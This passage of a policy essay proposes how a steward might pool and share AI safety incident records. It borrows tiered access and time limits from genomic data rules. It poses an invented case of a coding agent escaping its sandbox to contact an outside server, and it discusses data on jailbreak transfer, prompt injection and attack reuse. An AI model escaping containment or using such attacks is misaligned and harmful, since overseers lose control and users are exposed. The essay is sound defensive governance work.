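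Lawyers would still worry that an opponent could use a report to work out which logs to ask for, so some companies would continue to write cautiously. A federal agency's promise of leniency would be a poor substitute for legislation, because only legislation could bind the courts. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is therefore sensible, provided that somebody compares the reports from before and after. The protection would achieve little if companies sent in more reports but left out what their engineers knew.

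## Applying the genomic rules to three AI safety records

A safe harbour might bring in more reports, but a steward would still have to decide who can see their contents. The three records below are invented, though each resembles something that has happened.

- Near miss: a developer tests a coding agent in an environment that should have no internet access. The agent finds a connection that the engineers overlooked and sends a request to an outside server. A firewall that another team set up for a different purpose stops the request.
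- Jailbreak: a university researcher writes a prompt that gets models from four developers to help with cyberattacks. One of the four models is open-weight.
- Dangerous-capability result: in a trial before release, a model with its safeguards switched off helps biology graduates solve problems in growing viruses much better than a search engine does.

The steward sorts the fields within each record into tiers, because one record may contain both a harmless lesson and a working attack. Anyone can see the open fields, and approved applicants can see the controlled ones. Restricted fields go only to people who have to act on them, such as the developers of the affected models. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in AI systems, similarly makes its sanitised prompts and scoring rules public but shares full transcripts only with peer reviewers and affected companies, who may not redistribute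 them.

The table applies the four questions for any sharing agreement to the invented records. Its time limits are judgements, not research findings.

| | Near miss | Jailbreak | Capability result | Genomic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open fields | Which control failed, what stopped the agent, how to fix the fault | Finder, date and general type of flaw; later, severity and repair times | Research question, general method, participants' expertise, overall level of risk | Borrows Toronto's marker paper and the NIH's open study descriptions |
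| Controlled fields | Developer's name, detailed timeline, edited logs | How the attack works, without its wording; which models it affects | Detailed methods and analysis | Borrows the NIH's review of each project and IBBIS's reasons for refusal |
| Restricted fields | Full logs, which stay with the developer | Exact prompt and the models' answers | Test questions, transcripts, full account of how someone could cause harm | Borrows the secure systems proposed for the most dangerous virus data |
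| Release clock | Open fields within two weeks of discovery; developer's name after a year | Affected developers at once; dated notice within a week; controlled fields after repair or 90 days; yearly review of the prompt | Government testers at once; open fields at the model's release or after 90 days, whichever is sooner; yearly review of the rest | Borrows Bermuda's early release for near misses; rejects the fixed expiry of the NIH's 2007 embargo; adds the review date that the NIH's 2008 closure lacked |
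| Permitted uses | Prevention, research, public statistics | Repair, testing, training models to detect or refuse attacks | Checking the result, building safeguards | Borrows GISAID's ban on redistribution; rejects, for defensive models, the NIH's limits on sharing trained models |
| Deciding body | Steward's staff, using a published checklist | Duty officer for urgent warnings; committee with outside members for access | Government testing institute, advised by biosecurity experts | Borrows the data access committee; rejects GISAID's in-house appeals |
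| Sanction | A developer that conceals facts loses legal protection for its report | Suspension; permanent removal for a deliberate leak | Suspension or removal, and loss of any related government contract | Borrows the NIH's suspensions; lacks its power over grants |

### Whose secret a near miss is

The limits on using a genomic record come largely from the person it describes, who agreed to some uses and not others. In the near miss, almost everything confidential belongs to the company that made the mistake. The company's embarrassment is a much weaker reason for secrecy than a patient's privacy, particularly if the mistake could have harmed other people.

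Confidentiality is still worth offering because it persuades companies to report, but an inducement can have an end date. The developer's name becomes public after a year, while the words of any real user in the logs stay private permanently. Some companies would report less if they knew the steward would eventually name them. A year gives them time to fix the fault, and a narrow safe harbour would still keep the report out of court. If companies stopped reporting anyway, the steward should keep their names confidential, because other developers need the lessons in a report more than the name of the company that filed it.

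Leaving out the company's name may not hide its identity for even a year. Few companies test agents this capable, so the date and the make of the software could identify the company, much as a few dozen genetic variants can identify a person. The open version should give only the quarter and the general kind of software.

The near-miss record suits the Bermuda approach best. A warning to look for overlooked connections is useful to other developers and gives an attacker very little information. Two weeks is much longer than Bermuda's 24 hours, but somebody has to work out what went wrong before there is a lesson to share.

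### How long jailbreaks keep working

Unlike a genome, a jailbreak may become nearly useless within weeks, at least on a closed model. Within 18 days of the US government's restriction of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic was blocking a single technique under intense government pressure, so other fixes may take longer.

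Repairs take longer when many companies are involved. For *Whisper Leak* (2025), researchers told 28 language model providers in June about a side-channel flaw, which leaks information indirectly and is not a jailbreak. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several had not replied when the researchers published in November.

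Without an outer limit, the slowest of these companies would have decided when anyone else could learn of the flaw. A 90-day limit would have expired around September, before Microsoft's repair. Disclosure before the repair is tolerable if the steward gives approved applicants only a description of the attack and still withholds its wording.

Old jailbreaks also tend to work less well on new models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports tests of successive Claude models against the catalogue of known jailbreaks kept by 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme. Of these, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8, and at least 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN also promotes a scanner for such tests, so it has an interest in showing that old attacks still matter. *JailMeter*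 (2026) reports a similar trend for 11 published jailbreak methods tested on 12 Llama and GPT models. Success rates generally fell on newer models, although larger ones were sometimes more susceptible because they were better at following complicated prompts.

Fixes and newer models do not help people who still run an old open-weight model. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that models adapted from a released base model inherit its vulnerability to jailbreaks, so a flaw can survive in products whose makers have never heard of it. In the invented case, the exact prompt would therefore stay restricted even after the three closed developers had blocked it.

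Anthropic's draft severity scale suggests when the steward could release a restricted jailbreak. The scale rates a jailbreak relative to the tools attackers already have. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, before any other tool could. That would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The steward could rescore restricted jailbreaks each year and release those that had fallen to zero. A genome can't become harmless in this way, and may become more sensitive as scientists learn to read more from it.

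Nobody appears to have followed a set of jailbreaks from disclosure until they stopped working. A pool's steward could collect this evidence by retesting each attack regularly and recording the dates. The results would be a better basis for time limits than the guesses in the table.

### How well jailbreaks transfer

The steward should decide whom to warn based on how often an attack on one model works on another. The most detailed recent figures are for indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Unlike in an ordinary jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

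*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

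Forty-four attacks are a small sample, and contestants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model to use on another, which may exaggerate transfer. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found the same pattern in an earlier competition. It also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak's transfer depended on how strong it was against the original model and how similarly the two models represented text internally.

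A steward should therefore test each new jailbreak on many models before deciding whom to warn, and assume that any jailbreak that works on a well-defended model threatens most of the others. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, do this testing and authorise public disclosure. Both have the expertise, but a foreign developer might hesitate to send a working attack to the NSA because it is an intelligence agency.

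Dziemian and colleagues already release their data in tiers. Anyone can download the testing software and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model. Each participating developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute receive everything. This arrangement keeps each company's weaknesses from its rivals, but the transfer results suggest that it withholds too much, because competitors do not receive the attacks on Opus 4.5, many of which would work on their own models. In the invented case, by contrast, all four developers get the prompt at once.

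### A result that nobody can patch

The capability result describes what a model can do without safeguards, so there is no flaw to repair. The developer can strengthen the safeguards, but the details stay sensitive until other widely available models can give the same help. That could take months or years, so the table lists a yearly review instead of an expiry date.

The tiers mostly follow the Frontier Model Forum's proposal for biological tests, which also suggests ways to publish a little more without much risk. A developer could publish a sample question with the name of the virus removed. It could say how many hours its staff spent getting the model to perform its best, but not how they did it. It could also tell trusted networks that a model has an exploitable weakness without naming the model or the method.

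Under the Forum's proposal, developers may publish less when a result is alarming. The table keeps the same fields open for every result, so readers cannot infer bad news from a missing field. The open fields tell potential attackers that a dangerous model exists, but this matters little while they have no access to it. If the model is already public and its safeguards are weak, the steward should delay the whole summary until the developer has strengthened them.

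Because the developer wants to release the model, a government institute decides what the public can know about the risk. This rejects the Bermuda approach almost entirely, since publishing the full result early could help someone grow a virus, and nobody could withdraw the result once it was public.

### Models trained on pooled attacks

The NIH restricts models trained on its controlled genomes because they might memorise the data. Memorisation is a smaller worry for models trained on a pool of jailbreaks. A model that had learned to write new attacks would be dangerous even if it could not reproduce any example from the pool, so only approved users should have it.

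Developers should be free to put models that detect or refuse attacks in their products. But a detector is safer on the developer's own servers than as a download, because an attacker with a copy could test thousands of prompts against it unnoticed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a clearinghouse could securely host shared data for training such detectors. If developers trained them on the clearinghouse's computers, they would not all need copies of the attacks.

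### Sanctions without a funder

Unlike the genome centres, most AI developers don't depend on a public funder, so a steward can take away little except access to the pool and any legal protection for reporting.

The transfer results make this problem worse. Attacks that beat the best-defended model are useful to almost every developer, but that model's developer learns very little from attacks on weaker models. The company with the most valuable records therefore gains the least from the pool, and expulsion by the steward would hurt it the least. It would need some other reason to contribute, such as a law or a large government contract.

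Suspension should work better against universities and small companies, which cannot easily get the material elsewhere. But it's a mild penalty for someone who sells a working attack, so the user agreement should also let the steward sue for damages.

### If someone steals the pool

A collection of working attacks would be worth stealing, and vetting its users may not keep it safe. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives selected security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's software so that they can protect their customers. In the summer of 2025, hackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into dozens of government agencies and companies, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit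 SharePoint Flaw* reports that MAPP members received notices about the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that attacks began as early as 7 July.

The timing suggests a leak but does not prove one, especially since a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft took the possibility seriously enough to change its rules. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government no longer receive sample attack code. They get a general written description, which Windows Central says arrives at the same time as the patch.

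People who receive an attack for good reasons may also misuse it. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from an online game in which players used language models to guard virtual bank accounts and could read every attack made on their own accounts. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10 per cent of the time. The rate was 0.03 per cent for similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached the player.

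Seeing the attacks also seems to have helped players defend themselves. After a player changed a defence, the exact text that had beaten it worked 36 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent. But the change did not protect other players, on whom the same kinds of attack still worked about a quarter of the time.

The game rewarded attacks and used models from 2023, so professional engineers would presumably behave better. Most reuse came from players who were already attacking a lot, which suggests that the steward should watch its heaviest users especially closely.

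Splitting the storage would make theft less rewarding. The steward would keep an index, and each developer would keep the text of the attacks on its own models, so a thief would have to break into several organisations to get everything. The index would still need protection, because it would show which models had unrepaired flaws.

Split storage would also let a developer alter an embarrassing file. *Unvalidated Trust* mentions a safeguard called a cryptographic commitment, which in its simplest form is a short code computed from a file. The code reveals almost nothing about the contents, but it no longer matches the file if anyone changes a word. If the steward kept the codes, it could detect tampering, and a researcher could later prove that they had a jailbreak on a certain date.

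The steward could also let people query the attacks without downloading them. A researcher would submit a new defence, and the steward would run the attacks against it and return only the score. Dziemian and colleagues offer to run tests on their full benchmark on request, and Chen and colleagues suggest that tools let the owners of AI applications test a repaired defence without exporting the attack. This reduces the number of copies, but answers can also leak information, as happened with the genomic beacons. Someone who submitted many slightly different defences might work out what the attacks had in common, so the steward would have to limit and log the queries.

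The steward could also share fixes or detectors without sharing the attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a minimum standard for safeguards that FAR.AI published with its leaderboard and built entirely from the defences of peer developers. A company with weak safeguards can learn a lot from such a standard without seeing a jailbreak. But a developer that receives only a fix cannot check whether it stops the original attack on its own model. Fixes can also reveal flaws, since attackers sometimes work backwards from a software repair to the weakness it closed.

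Split storage combined with queries seems the best arrangement for most jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that would help someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties should not enter the pool. Their finders should send them directly to the affected developers and a government institute, which could give the pool a detector and a severity score. Theft of the pooled jailbreaks would do less lasting harm than theft of a genome database, because many of them would stop working as developers repaired their models. Those that worked on open-weight models, however, would keep working for as long as people ran the old copies.
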